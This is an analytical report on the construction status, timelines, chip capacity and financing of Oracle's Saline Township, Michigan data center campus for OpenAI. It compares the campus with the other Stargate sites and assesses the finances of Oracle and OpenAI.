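In April 2026, Related Digital announced the $16 billion financing for the Saline campus. In the announcement, Mahesh Thiagarajan, an executive vice president at Oracle, said the project reflects Oracle's "deep commitment to Michigan and to powering the future of AI" in the country. Michigan Public reported the same day that Oracle had said the campus would power "the future of AI in the United States". Thiagarajan was describing Oracle's aims as a company, and the news report turned his statement into a prediction about one campus.

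The same announcement does call Michigan a "cornerstone" of the national buildout. Pitcock had gone further in December 2025, writing that America was closer to winning the AI race thanks to Michigan.

Saline is too small a part of the country's capacity for the stronger reading. The top five AI data centers in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking by planned IT power all exceeded 1,500 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin came first at 2,263 MW, more than twice Saline's size. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW) and Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic (1,037 MW) can already draw more than Saline will when it is finished, according to Epoch AI. The 99 data centers that Epoch tracks, most of them American, have 15.7 GW of IT power. Saline would add about 6% to that total, which will be much larger by 2028.

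Saline looks larger when measured by computing power, but this comparison is better evidence of how quickly chips improve than of Saline's importance. Epoch estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were equal to about 20 million H100s. Saline's projected capacity, equal to 2.88 million H100s, would be 14% of that, but it would come from newer chips that Oracle may install in 2028.

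The phrase fits Oracle's whole program for OpenAI better. The program's five campuses would have 5.9 GW of IT power, more than a third of what the 99 data centers in Epoch's dataset have today, and Oracle would supply most of it to a single AI company.

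## June to December 2026: which campuses have been delivered and where Saline stands

By early December 2026, OpenAI was using computers at only one of Oracle's five Stargate campuses, Abilene. Shackelford County was close to getting its first working racks. Saline had one enclosed building and a nearly finished power connection, but no company has mentioned any chips there. Saline still looks likely to be the third campus to open, because the remaining two are waiting for permission to connect or generate their power.

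### From foundations to working chips

A data center goes through five steps before the customer can use it. The developer builds the shell (the foundations, frame, roof and walls). Crews then connect the power and install the cooling. Next, the developer hands the building to Oracle, which installs the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers, and wires them together. Last, OpenAI checks the machines and accepts them. At Abilene this check now takes only 24 hours, according to *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026).

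Companies use the word "delivery" for both the third step and the fifth. In June Oracle was awaiting delivery of Saline's first buildings from the developer. In September Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said the company had delivered most of Abilene, by which he meant delivery to the customer. Epoch AI assumes that delivery to the customer includes installed chips that are ready to use, which seems right because Magouyrk also gave the number of chips.

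The steps also overlap. At Abilene, the builder Crusoe started clearing land at the end of May 2024, and Oracle began bringing in racks in June 2025, three months before the interior work was due to finish. Epoch estimates that the first building was fully running by late September, 16 months after clearing began. A site can be announced as live a few months before all of it works. Crusoe announced that month that the two-building first phase was "live", but satellite images still showed trucks and construction equipment around the second building, and Epoch dates that building's full operation to late December.

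This is how far each campus had come, according to the latest reports available in early December:

| Campus | Buildings | Power | Chips delivered to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | All 8 roofed | Substation and on-site plant look complete | 618 MW by September 10; campus "nearly complete" in November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Framing on 3 of 10 in April; racks due in the first halls | On-site gas; campus fully permitted | None reported; first racks due around December |
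| Saline Township, Michigan | First of 3 halls enclosed; the rest under construction | Transmission towers complete; electrical systems in testing | None |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2 of 4 about half roofed in July | Application for the grid connection revised in September | None |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Frames going up, no finished roofs in June | Air permit still under review in October | None |

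The 618 MW at Abilene is about 11% of the IT power planned for the five campuses. None of it counts toward the 4.5-gigawatt contract, which covers capacity beyond Abilene. So nearly a year and a half after the companies announced that contract, OpenAI had apparently received no working capacity from the four campuses meant to fill it.

### What Oracle had delivered by September

On September 10 Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had delivered 850 MW of AI capacity, with more than 300,000 AI chips, since the end of May. That was almost three times the previous quarter's total and 73% of the previous fiscal year's, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The 73% figure implies that Oracle delivered about 1,160 MW that year.

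These figures cover all of Oracle's customers. Abilene received 131,000 of the chips, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. At Crusoe's figure of 50,000 chips per building, that is 2.6 buildings, or about 270 MW. Oracle's percentages for the campus give about the same result. It had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity by June, according to The Next Web, and 75% by September. The difference is 33% of the campus's 824 MW, or 272 MW.

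Abilene accounts for about a third of the 850 MW but more than 40% of the stated number of chips. The remaining capacity averages about 3.4 kilowatts per chip, compared with 2.1 at Abilene. This difference may mean that Oracle has delivered well over 300,000 chips, or that it counts megawatts differently at other sites. The 850 MW figure is good evidence that Oracle can install machines very quickly, but it can't reliably be added to figures for IT power without more detail.

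In June, Magouyrk expected Oracle to deliver another 35% of the Abilene campus within three months, and it delivered 33%. After that delivery, OpenAI had six of the eight buildings.

The start date for the last two buildings is less certain. Epoch AI lists them as running from November 1, but it estimated that date by comparing satellite images with the progress of an earlier building, and its estimates for Abilene have been too early before. Its April survey counted four buildings as operational, but later that month Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 MW, which is two buildings, and Epoch moved the other two to late May. On November 20 Oracle called the campus "nearly complete", so it had probably not delivered everything by then.

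Magouyrk said on the September call, shortly after GPT-6 Astra's release, that OpenAI had trained the model at Abilene. Neither company has disclosed how many chips the training used or whether other sites contributed. But Oracle had delivered only 42% of the campus by June, so much of the training probably ran on less than half of the planned machines. Evidently, a campus can be very useful to OpenAI long before its last building opens. That is encouraging for Saline, where the first hall may open a year or more before the third.

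### Shackelford County's first racks

Magouyrk described Shackelford as Oracle's next gigawatt-scale campus. In mid-April, satellite images showed steel frames for three of its ten buildings and a partly finished roof on one. Vantage, the developer, had promised the first building for late 2026. Epoch AI points out that this date refers to the handover to the tenant, not full operation.

Epoch AI expects that building to be fully running in August 2027, six months after its construction is due to finish. Oracle has described a faster schedule, saying on November 20 that the handover of Nvidia Vera Rubin racks in Shackelford's data halls was on track for "the coming weeks".

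Oracle did not specify who would hand the racks to whom. If it meant that OpenAI would receive working racks, the Shackelford campus would provide its first computing power around the end of 2026. That is eight months before Epoch's estimate for the first building, but the two dates may be compatible because a few racks can start running before the full building does. At Abilene, about three months passed between the first racks and full operation of the first building. If Shackelford takes the same time, its first building would be fully running in about March 2027, five months ahead of Epoch's estimate.

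The schedule may already have slipped slightly. In September Magouyrk promised that Oracle would deliver its first Vera Rubin systems to customers in the quarter ending November 30, but he did not say where. If he meant Shackelford, Oracle had only ten days left to keep the promise when it gave its timeline as the coming weeks.

### Permits in New Mexico and Wisconsin

On the September call, analysts asked whether delays at the New Mexico and Wisconsin campuses would hurt Oracle. Magouyrk replied that none of the New Mexico, Wisconsin, Shackelford or Michigan campuses had delivered any capacity that quarter. He said a gigawatt site opens in phases over many quarters, so a delay at one does not leave a sudden large gap. He also called it a "bad plan" to depend on every delivery arriving on time.

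*甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on the call by 龙, includes more of the reply. Magouyrk said construction was going well at both sites. Oracle was still applying for an air permit in New Mexico and working with the electricity regulator on grid supply in Wisconsin. He said neither site would affect the revenue or profit forecast for fiscal 2027.

That last assurance covers only the period to May 2027, when fiscal 2027 ends, and Epoch does not expect either campus to be complete until the end of 2028. Oracle could therefore fall many months behind schedule at both without losing any revenue it had forecast for fiscal 2027. Magouyrk's point about phases is stronger, because if a campus is late, OpenAI would at first be missing only the first portion. But if the campus is late because the whole site lacks a power supply, every later phase may be delayed too.

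The power supply is the problem at both. In New Mexico, the campus is due to run on its own fuel cells, which need an air permit from the state's environment department. Oracle wrote to the department in support of a permit in early March, then replaced the gas-fired design with fuel cells in April. Public review of the new application opened in June. In October, seven months after Oracle's first letter, its project team was still revising the proposal, this time to cut the permitted emissions by 35% after comments from the department and the public. The changes may well make approval easier.

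Epoch AI saw structural work on the main buildings in a June image but no completed roofs, so the builders have some time before a lack of electricity delays them. If the permit were still pending when the halls were ready, Oracle would be left with finished buildings and no approved way to power them.

The Port Washington campus in Wisconsin needs a new connection to the grid. American Transmission Co., which builds and runs power lines in the region, must first obtain a certificate from state regulators, and Oracle wrote on September 16 that it was working with the company on a revised application. Epoch AI judged that two buildings there were about half roofed in July and that the foundation of a third was half done. On October 2, Oracle offered to cover $300 million in rising costs from the Point Beach power plant for Wisconsin customers. Oracle presented the offer as a way to protect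 residents, though it may also help the company's case with regulators.

Unlike the campuses in New Mexico and Wisconsin, Saline already has approved power contracts, and the 18 transmission towers for its connection are standing. The Michigan Public Service Commission approved the contracts in December 2025, and the appeal against them is the main legal risk left to Saline's power supply. Unless the court overturns the approval, Saline should open before the other two campuses, even though Epoch gives all three the same completion date.

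Cleanview, a research company that tracks energy projects, also connects Stargate's pace with its power plants. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 6.8 GW of generation that Stargate's developers are building for themselves. Early in the program, Cleanview found that Crusoe took 12 months from the first vertical construction at Abilene to get two buildings working, the fastest it had recorded. Epoch's figure for the second building would be 15 months. Saline needs no power plant of its own, so its completion date depends more on building the data halls.

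### When did work at Saline begin?

Sources give three dates for the start of construction, each referring to a different event. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to December 4, 2025, two weeks before the state approved the power contracts. Oracle's tax application gives February 6, 2026. OpenAI wrote on June 1, 2026, that it and its partners had broken ground that day.

The June date is the least useful for establishing when construction began. *‘The Barn’ Opens Its Doors as AI Giants Make Their Case* (The Sun Times News, 2026) describes a ceremonial groundbreaking, with excavators working behind the speakers on a site that had been under construction for months. The trade press still reported the event as the real start, for instance in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026).

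The December and February dates are consistent if crews cleared the land first and began the buildings afterward. Pitcock wrote in December that Oracle expected "full construction" to start in the first quarter of 2026. Satellite images showed clearing still under way on January 20 and groundwork for the first hall on March 12. DBusiness' *Related Digital’s $16B Saline Township Data Center is Walbridge’s Largest Project Ever* also counts labor hours from the start of construction "this year".

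The difference also affects the challenge to Oracle's tax break. If clearing land counts as construction, the six-month deadline for a new application passed in early June, two months earlier than Ellis Boal argues. The December date is the right one for comparing Saline with Abilene, because Epoch also measures Abilene from the first clearing.

### How far the buildings have come

Work sped up over the summer. On June 1 the partners reported more than 700 workers and 300,000 hours of labor. By August 27 there were more than 1,800 workers and the total had reached a million hours, according to Related Digital (2026). The increase works out to about 56,000 hours a week, or 45 per worker if the workforce grew steadily, so the two reports are consistent. The developer expects more than 2,500 construction jobs in all, so the workforce had probably not peaked.

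By late August, crews had put up 12,000 tons of structural steel, laid about 45 miles of duct for electrical cable and poured 25,900 cubic yards of concrete. Related Digital did not say how much the whole campus needs, so these totals do not show what percentage of the work was done. Spread over the 1.65 million square feet of the three halls, the concrete would be only about five inches thick. Some of it must also have gone into foundations and other structures, so a good deal of the floor and foundation work probably remained.

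The first hall, which Oracle calls Compute 01, is well ahead of the other two. Oracle described it as "nearing completion" on June 1, less than three months after a satellite image had shown only groundwork. At best, this was true only of the shell. In autumn 2026, Oracle reported that the hall was fully enclosed but that workers were still installing and testing the main electrical systems.

One permit may still be outstanding. On July 31, *Saline River at center of permit request* (Braddock, 2026) reported a new request connected to the campus and involving the river. Oracle's list of announcements includes many statements about permits in New Mexico and Wisconsin but none about this one. The pace of work in August suggests that the request was not delaying the main buildings, though it could still affect later parts of the site.

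No company has published a date for handing the first hall to Oracle. Abilene offers two ways to estimate when the hall might be running:

- Abilene's first two buildings took about 16 and 19 months from land clearing to full operation. Counting from December 4, 2025, Saline's first hall would follow between April and July 2027.
- Abilene's fourth building had a complete roof in late September 2025, and Epoch estimates that it was operational eight months later. Saline's first hall was enclosed by autumn 2026, so the same interval would end around the middle of 2027.

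Oracle would need to receive the building three to six months earlier, judging by Abilene's first racks and Epoch's allowance for Shackelford. That suggests a handover between the end of 2026 and spring 2027, which fits the electricity contract allowing the campus to start drawing power in January.

The estimate could be too early because Saline's halls are larger than Abilene's buildings. If Saline's 988 MW of IT power is spread evenly, each hall will have about 330 MW, more than three times as much as a building at Abilene. Oracle would probably fill such a hall in stages, so OpenAI might get its first machines in spring 2027 and the rest some months later.

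### 2027 or 2028?

DTE told investors in July 2026 that it expected the campus to come online by the end of 2027. DTE's president, Joi Harris, called the project "on track, fully approved and under construction", according to Utility Dive's *DTE ties rate stability to data center projects* (2026). Epoch expects all three halls to be running by the end of 2028.

The dates differ mostly because they refer to different things. DTE's matches the month when full power is due, while Epoch's is for when the last chips are working and includes a year's allowance for delay. A campus could "come online" in 2027 with just one working hall, though local readers can easily take DTE's date as the completion of the data center.

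DTE's other statements also allow for a later finish. When it first presented the deal to investors, it said the campus's demand would grow over two to three years, according to Utility Dive. In spring 2026, Harris said demand would grow "over the next several years". DTE needs its new batteries only for the later part of that growth, so a battery shortage would mostly affect the later halls.

Abilene's pace suggests that the whole Saline campus will be finished in 2028. Almost 14 months after Abilene's first building was fully operational, Oracle said that campus was nearly complete. If Saline's first hall starts running between April and July 2027, the same interval puts the last one between June and September 2028. That is half a year or more after DTE's date and several months before Epoch's.

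Oracle could go faster than that. It delivered 850 MW to its customers in a single quarter, not much less than Saline's full capacity, so installing the machines need not take long once the halls are ready. Construction of the second and third halls is more likely to limit the pace, and the companies have published very little about it except that work has started.

The 2027 date also matters to DTE's customers. In April, DTE filed for an electricity rate increase of more than $470 million. It has said it plans not to ask for another until at least 2028, provided that the campus comes online on schedule and regulators give other approvals. A late opening at Saline would give DTE a reason to ask sooner. Utility Dive describes the condition as the data center "beginning operations", so one working hall might be enough to satisfy it.

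### Why Oracle did not mention Saline in November

In its November 20 statement, Oracle reported progress at Abilene and Shackelford but left out Saline, New Mexico and Wisconsin. Oracle issued the statement mainly to rebut doubts about its funding. Abilene is the campus OpenAI already uses, and Shackelford is the next one due to provide computing power.

The omission suggests that Saline was not about to deliver chips, since Oracle would have had every reason to mention it, and this agrees with the estimates above. But it is poor evidence that Saline is late. That autumn, Oracle's web page about its data centers described construction progress at Saline in some detail but showed only photographs of Shackelford. The lack of detail was not a sign that Shackelford had stalled, and a few weeks later Oracle was promising racks there.

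Oracle's description of Shackelford as "fully permitted" is a little more informative. That description would not have been true of New Mexico in October, and probably not of Wisconsin. Saline had its main power approvals, but Oracle may have been reluctant to call it fully permitted because of the river permit and the court appeal. More likely, Oracle had nothing new to announce about Saline.

### Which chips Saline will get

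Oracle and OpenAI have not said which chips Saline will use. Epoch AI expects the Stargate sites to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips and later its Rubin chips. A hall that opens in 2027 would most likely get Rubin, which Oracle is already installing at Shackelford.

Epoch's forecast for Shackelford can be used to refine the one for Saline. It assumes about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the five buildings due by March 2028 and nearly 3,000 in those due later, probably because it expects a second version of Rubin by then. If Saline's first hall opens in 2027 with the earlier version and the other two open in mid-2028 with the later one, the campus would have:

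(329 MW × 2,200) + (659 MW × 2,975) ≈ 2.7 million H100-equivalents

That is about 6% less than Epoch's projection of 2.88 million for a campus that opens all at once at the end of 2028. The first hall would account for 0.7 million of it.

### Will Saline train models or serve users?

The companies have described what Saline's computers might achieve, but not whether OpenAI will use them to train models, run finished ones, or both. At the June ceremony, Sam Altman said the campus "could very well turn into the site where cancer gets cured". Oracle officials have suggested uses in health care, agriculture and transportation, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026). Such uses require models to be both trained and run, so neither remark shows which work Saline will do. OpenAI came closest in its June statement, which mentioned both better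 models and cheaper service, but it was describing its whole program.

Saline would be large enough for training. Its first hall alone, at 0.7 million H100-equivalents, would have about 70% more computing power than Abilene had in June 2026, when OpenAI was probably training GPT-6 Astra or had just finished. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s if the trend continued. The finished campus would have slightly more computing power than that. Its three halls would also be next to each other on one site, which helps because chips training a model together must constantly exchange results.

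It is more doubtful that OpenAI will want to use Saline for its largest training runs. By the time the campus is complete in 2028, a record run will presumably need more than 2.5 million H100s, and Epoch projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents at Shackelford and 5.1 million in New Mexico. OpenAI could reserve those campuses for the biggest models and use Saline for smaller ones, for experiments, or for answering users. It could also link several campuses for one run, but it has not announced such a plan for Saline.

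Serving users requires less of a site than training models does, because OpenAI can divide the requests among many data centers and any hall with modern chips can handle them. The same machines can switch between the two, so OpenAI does not have to decide how to use the campus before it opens.

Saline will therefore most likely be used for both training and serving users. In 2027 the first hall would have some of the newest chips OpenAI can get, and a large group of new chips is hardest to replace in training. As newer campuses open, Saline's machines would probably spend more of their time serving users. Oracle's experience with older chips suggests that Saline's would still be in demand as they age. Most of the Oracle chips whose contracts came up for renewal last summer were at least four years old, and customers took all of those up for renewal.

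## September to December 2026: whether Oracle and OpenAI can pay for the contract

Related Digital has raised the money for Saline's buildings, so it can finish the three halls even if Oracle or OpenAI has financial trouble. But Oracle still has to buy $30–40 billion of chips and networking for the halls, and it will owe rent whether or not the computers bring in revenue. Oracle plans to recover both costs from OpenAI, which spends far more than it takes in.

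Oracle also has to pay for the other campuses in the contract. If they need as much equipment per gigawatt as Saline does, the chips and networking for all 4.5 GW will cost $135–180 billion. Oracle's total capital spending was $55.66 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### What would Saline earn for Oracle?

At its headline figures of $300 billion over five years for 4.5 GW, the contract averages $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year, or about $13.2 billion a year for Saline's 988 MW of IT power. Actual payments will start low and rise as Oracle opens more capacity. Oracle's October 2025 plan gives an idea of the increase, with cloud infrastructure revenue growing from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $34 billion, $77 billion, $129 billion and then $166 billion in fiscal 2030 (Oracle, 2025). Those figures cover all of Oracle's customers, and the company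 has since set new targets.

The even split may also understate the price of each gigawatt in operation. If an average of 80% of the 4.5 GW were running over the five years, $300 billion would come to $16.7 billion per gigawatt a year. Neither company has published the payment schedule or the terms on which OpenAI could reduce its order, so the $13.2 billion is only an illustration.

Even so, it is useful to set it against Saline's known costs:

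- The chips and networking cost $6–8 billion a year if Oracle spreads their price over five years.
- The rent has to cover at least the $1.05 billion of yearly interest on the project bonds.
- Fixed charges for electricity and batteries are about $0.47 billion.

These add up to $7.5–9.5 billion, which leaves Oracle 28–43% of the revenue before it pays for fuel, staff, taxes and its own interest. That is fairly close to the 30–40% gross margin that Oracle gave for its AI infrastructure customers, according to CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* (2025).

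Oracle has to pay for the chips near the start, before most of OpenAI's payments arrive. After rent and fixed electricity charges, Oracle would receive about $11.7 billion a year from Saline, so it would need roughly three years of full payments to recover the price of the machines. If OpenAI stopped paying after one year, Oracle would still be $18–28 billion short of recovering that price.

### How much cash Oracle is using

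Oracle's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus its capital spending, was negative $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. It spent $5.7 billion more on capital projects than it had told investors to expect. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it reported these figures in June and said it would raise another $40 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*).

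On September 10 Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told investors to expect $90–95 billion of capital spending in fiscal 2027, which runs to May 2027. She said at most $70 billion of this would be Oracle's own net cash. Customers' advance payments are meant to cover much of the difference.

In the quarter that ended on August 31, Oracle's operations brought in a record $23 billion and it spent $28 billion on capital projects, so its free cash flow was negative $5 billion. Net of prepayments, the capital spending was $18 billion, which means customers had paid about $10 billion in advance. Without that money, free cash flow would have been negative $15 billion.

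Rod Dubitsky, a critic of Oracle's credit ratings, argues that prepayments should not count as operating cash, because Oracle's own accounts treat them as a loan (Dubitsky, 2026, *AI Patient Zero*). His warning about the trend is fair, since Oracle will have to provide the computing after it has spent the money. But a customer that has paid in advance is less likely to abandon the contract. Oracle can reasonably present prepayments as customers sharing the cost, as long as investors don't mistake them for profit.

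Maxson also said that Oracle expects to turn about half of its remaining performance obligations (RPO) into revenue within 36 months. RPO stood at $664 billion at the end of August, so half is $332 billion. Dubitsky writes that Oracle expects only 13% of the total, or $86 billion, in the first 12 months. The other $246 billion would have to come in the following two years, an average of $123 billion a year. Oracle can earn that much only if its new campuses, including Saline, open roughly on time.

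### The October targets and the November raise

At an investor day on October 28, Oracle set a target of more than $225 billion in revenue for fiscal 2030, with an operating margin of at least 40% (Oracle, 2026). That requires revenue to grow by over 35% a year from fiscal 2026. Oracle also expects positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, and at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. From then on it plans to pay for its own growth.

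Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new money from the capital markets over the whole investment cycle, fiscal 2027 to 2030, excluding refinancing. It raised the full amount within a week. On November 2 it sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each and about $10 billion of notes at interest rates of 7.000% to 8.650%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

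Borrowing has become more expensive for Oracle. In April, its notes due in 2040 yielded about 6.4%, while the Saline project bonds, which were supposed to be riskier, paid 7.5%. By November, Oracle was paying over a percentage point more on its most expensive new notes than the Saline bonds paid.

The November sale was part of the plan that Oracle had announced in June. Together with $20 billion of shares that Oracle had finished selling by the end of August, it completed the $40 billion that the company wanted for fiscal 2027, as ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) points out. Shares supplied about three-quarters of the money. Existing shareholders now own a smaller part of Oracle, but its lenders are better off than if it had borrowed the full $40 billion.

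### What "fully funded" means

On November 20, Oracle announced it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. It described itself as the first "hyperscaler", or very large cloud company, to be fully funded for this investment cycle. It said the financing from its October plan, "including vendor financing, is in place".

Oracle made the announcement one minute after the stock market closed and used it to dismiss in advance any media reports to the contrary. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company did not say which reports it meant. Oracle's shares rose by up to 3.3% in after-hours trading.

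The "fully funded" plan relies partly on money that Oracle has yet to earn, on customers who pay in advance or bring their own hardware, and on vendor financing, in which suppliers let Oracle pay later or lease the equipment. In its statement, Oracle did not name the vendors or give an amount for their financing. Vendor financing helps Oracle fill a hall with machines before OpenAI starts paying for it, but Oracle still has to pay for the machines eventually.

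The plan probably has little slack. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects Oracle's cash from operations to fall about $42 billion short of its spending in fiscal 2027. That would use up the whole $40 billion raise in one year, and Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until at least December 2027. If Oracle overspent in fiscal 2027 by the same percentage as the year before, the extra cost would be about $10 billion, as much as it raised from the November notes.

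Saline's schedule makes this harder. The second and third halls will probably need their chips in the first half of 2028, when Oracle has promised positive free cash flow. Two-thirds of Saline's equipment would cost $20–27 billion, and other campuses will need chips at around the same time. Oracle would find it hard to meet its target if it paid with its own cash, but it could still do so if Abilene and Shackelford County are earning enough by then, or if vendors and customers initially pay for much of the equipment.

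Oracle replied that it does not depend on further talks with vendors, which it called "just additional options". The continuing talks do not prove that Oracle is short of money, because a company with enough funding may still want cheaper funding. Oracle's claim seems believable if costs stay near the plan and customers pay on time, but it offers little reassurance about what would happen if OpenAI did not pay.

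### Doubts about Oracle's credit

S&P was already worried about that possibility in the summer. On July 9 it cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, with a stable outlook (Bolsamania, 2026, *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura*). Another one-step cut would make Oracle's debt "junk", and some institutions that are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell it.

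S&P had underestimated Oracle's spending and raised its forecast of yearly capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion, with the matching revenue still years away. It also named OpenAI as a key credit risk, since OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion that customers had then contracted to pay. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have data centers full of computers that nobody was paying to use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare computers for their own large businesses, but Oracle has much less work of its own to run on them. This comparison comes from 董's Chinese report on the downgrade, *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*.

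Some critics think S&P was too generous. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) argued in September that agencies may give companies time to prove a business model, but the numbers must also make sense. Dubitsky would rate Oracle about six notches lower. He complains that S&P kept the investment-grade rating in November partly because Oracle had promised to protect it. The best answer to that complaint is that Oracle kept its promise by selling shares, which was expensive.

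Investors in the bond market had been pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk since the summer, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. By November 12 it cost about 3% a year to insure Oracle's debt against default, compared with less than 0.6% a year earlier. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the usual assumption, the price implies a yearly default risk of:

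3% ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 5%

Over five years, that is a little more than a one-in-five chance. The true odds are probably lower, since sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk. Dubitsky also notes that the $18 billion loan for the New Mexico campus was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar. The Saline notes were at 95 cents in July.

Dubitsky mainly argues that Oracle's obligations are firmer than its income. Oracle has signed about $300 billion of binding leases and equipment orders, on top of $135 billion of debt. OpenAI may be unable to honor its contract, or may be able to leave it in ways that Oracle's leases don't allow. The leases also last much longer than the customers' contracts. Dubitsky calculates that the buildout would fall about $172 billion short if customers paid 75% of what they promised, and $514 billion short if they paid 25%.

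The shortfall grows by $342 billion when payments fall by 50 percentage points, or about $6.8 billion per point. If the relationship is linear, raising payments from 75% to 100% would remove $171 billion of the $172 billion shortfall. So even on a severe critic's figures, Oracle would roughly break even if its customers paid in full. It would have almost no margin, perhaps partly because the long leases include years for which Oracle has not yet signed a customer.

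Maxson responds to worries about cash by saying that each project produces it quickly once the computers are running, because most of the spending is over by then. The rough figures for Saline support this and also show why it matters so much whether OpenAI keeps paying for the first three years.

### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly, but its spending has grown faster. In the table, revenue for 2024 and 2025 comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), the 2025 cash burn from Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026), and the latest forecasts from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

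| Year | Revenue | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | Not included |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 2026, expected | $35 billion | $45 billion |
| 2027, forecast | $105 billion | $40 billion |

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast, because spending sped up in the second half of the year. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. Its rival Anthropic lost $567 million.

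OpenAI can probably pay its bills through 2027. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $11 billion by November 6, according to *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026). If investors have paid in all of that money, it is well above the $85 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 and 2027, even without counting any cash OpenAI already had.

That conclusion depends on revenue tripling in 2027. At the end of September, OpenAI's revenue was running at just under $50 billion a year, so it would have to average more than twice that rate in 2027. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027 instead of $40 billion, bringing the two-year total to $120 billion. It would then need new money while its payments to Oracle were rising.

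Dubitsky reports that S&P expects OpenAI's payments to make up more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028 and a greater share by fiscal 2030. A third of Oracle's $225 billion revenue target for fiscal 2030 would be $75 billion, more than twice OpenAI's revenue in 2026.

Oracle is also only one of OpenAI's suppliers. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In the July presentation, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. It now expects to burn $85 billion this year and next, which leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030 if the July total still holds. The recent overrun suggests that OpenAI could burn more.

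OpenAI has found it harder to raise money from investors. It first sought at least $30 billion this autumn at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then reduced the round to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after AI shares fell. The $11 billion was the first part of this round, although Dubitsky describes it as the whole, and in early December OpenAI was still trying to raise the rest. It has postponed its stock market listing, and it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Lenders also cut a loan to SoftBank secured on OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found OpenAI hard to value.

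Still, a company that can raise $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion is not close to running out of money. The greater danger to Saline comes from 2028 on, when the campus should be complete and OpenAI's payments to Oracle will be much larger. By then OpenAI will need either much more revenue or investors still willing to cover its losses.

### Could Oracle rent the chips to someone else?

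Oracle's best evidence that it could manage without OpenAI is the demand for its older chips. Customers renewed or took over every AI chip contract that expired last summer, mostly for chips at least four years old, and Magouyrk said they paid 20% more than under the original contracts. Customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips, according to 龙.

This is a strong reply to the claim that AI chips become worthless after three or four years. If Saline's machines hold their value equally well, Oracle will have more than enough time to recover their cost, and the years after OpenAI's contract could be very profitable.

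But the evidence covers a single quarter during a shortage, and Oracle did not say how many chips were involved. Chips that were at least four years old in the summer of 2026 date from before ChatGPT's release, when Oracle's AI business was much smaller. Finding new users for them was far easier than replacing OpenAI would be. OpenAI's contract could involve well over a million chips, many of which would become available together around 2032.

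In early December The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which may mean the market is already changing. At a site like Saline, where the power supply is fixed, older chips also use power that newer chips could use to do more work. Oracle might therefore earn more by replacing older chips even if customers still wanted to rent them.

Oracle would also have few possible replacements for OpenAI. Altman told Samsung executives on October 31 that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth in demand, according to a Korean newspaper that Dubitsky quotes. Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November, could afford a campus like Saline, but its interest would depend on why OpenAI was leaving. Anthropic would need the machines if it had taken customers from OpenAI, but if demand for AI had fallen in general, Oracle would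 struggle to find a tenant.

### What would happen at Saline

OpenAI could take less capacity than planned without failing. The contract is for "up to" 4.5 GW, though the private terms may set a minimum. A 10% cut would be 450 MW, nearly half of Saline's capacity.

OpenAI also has alternatives to Oracle. In July, while OpenAI was negotiating the Ohio lease, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) described the project as a first step toward OpenAI controlling its own infrastructure instead of renting it from companies such as Oracle. OpenAI expects the full Ohio campus to be complete by 2032, about when its Oracle contract could end.

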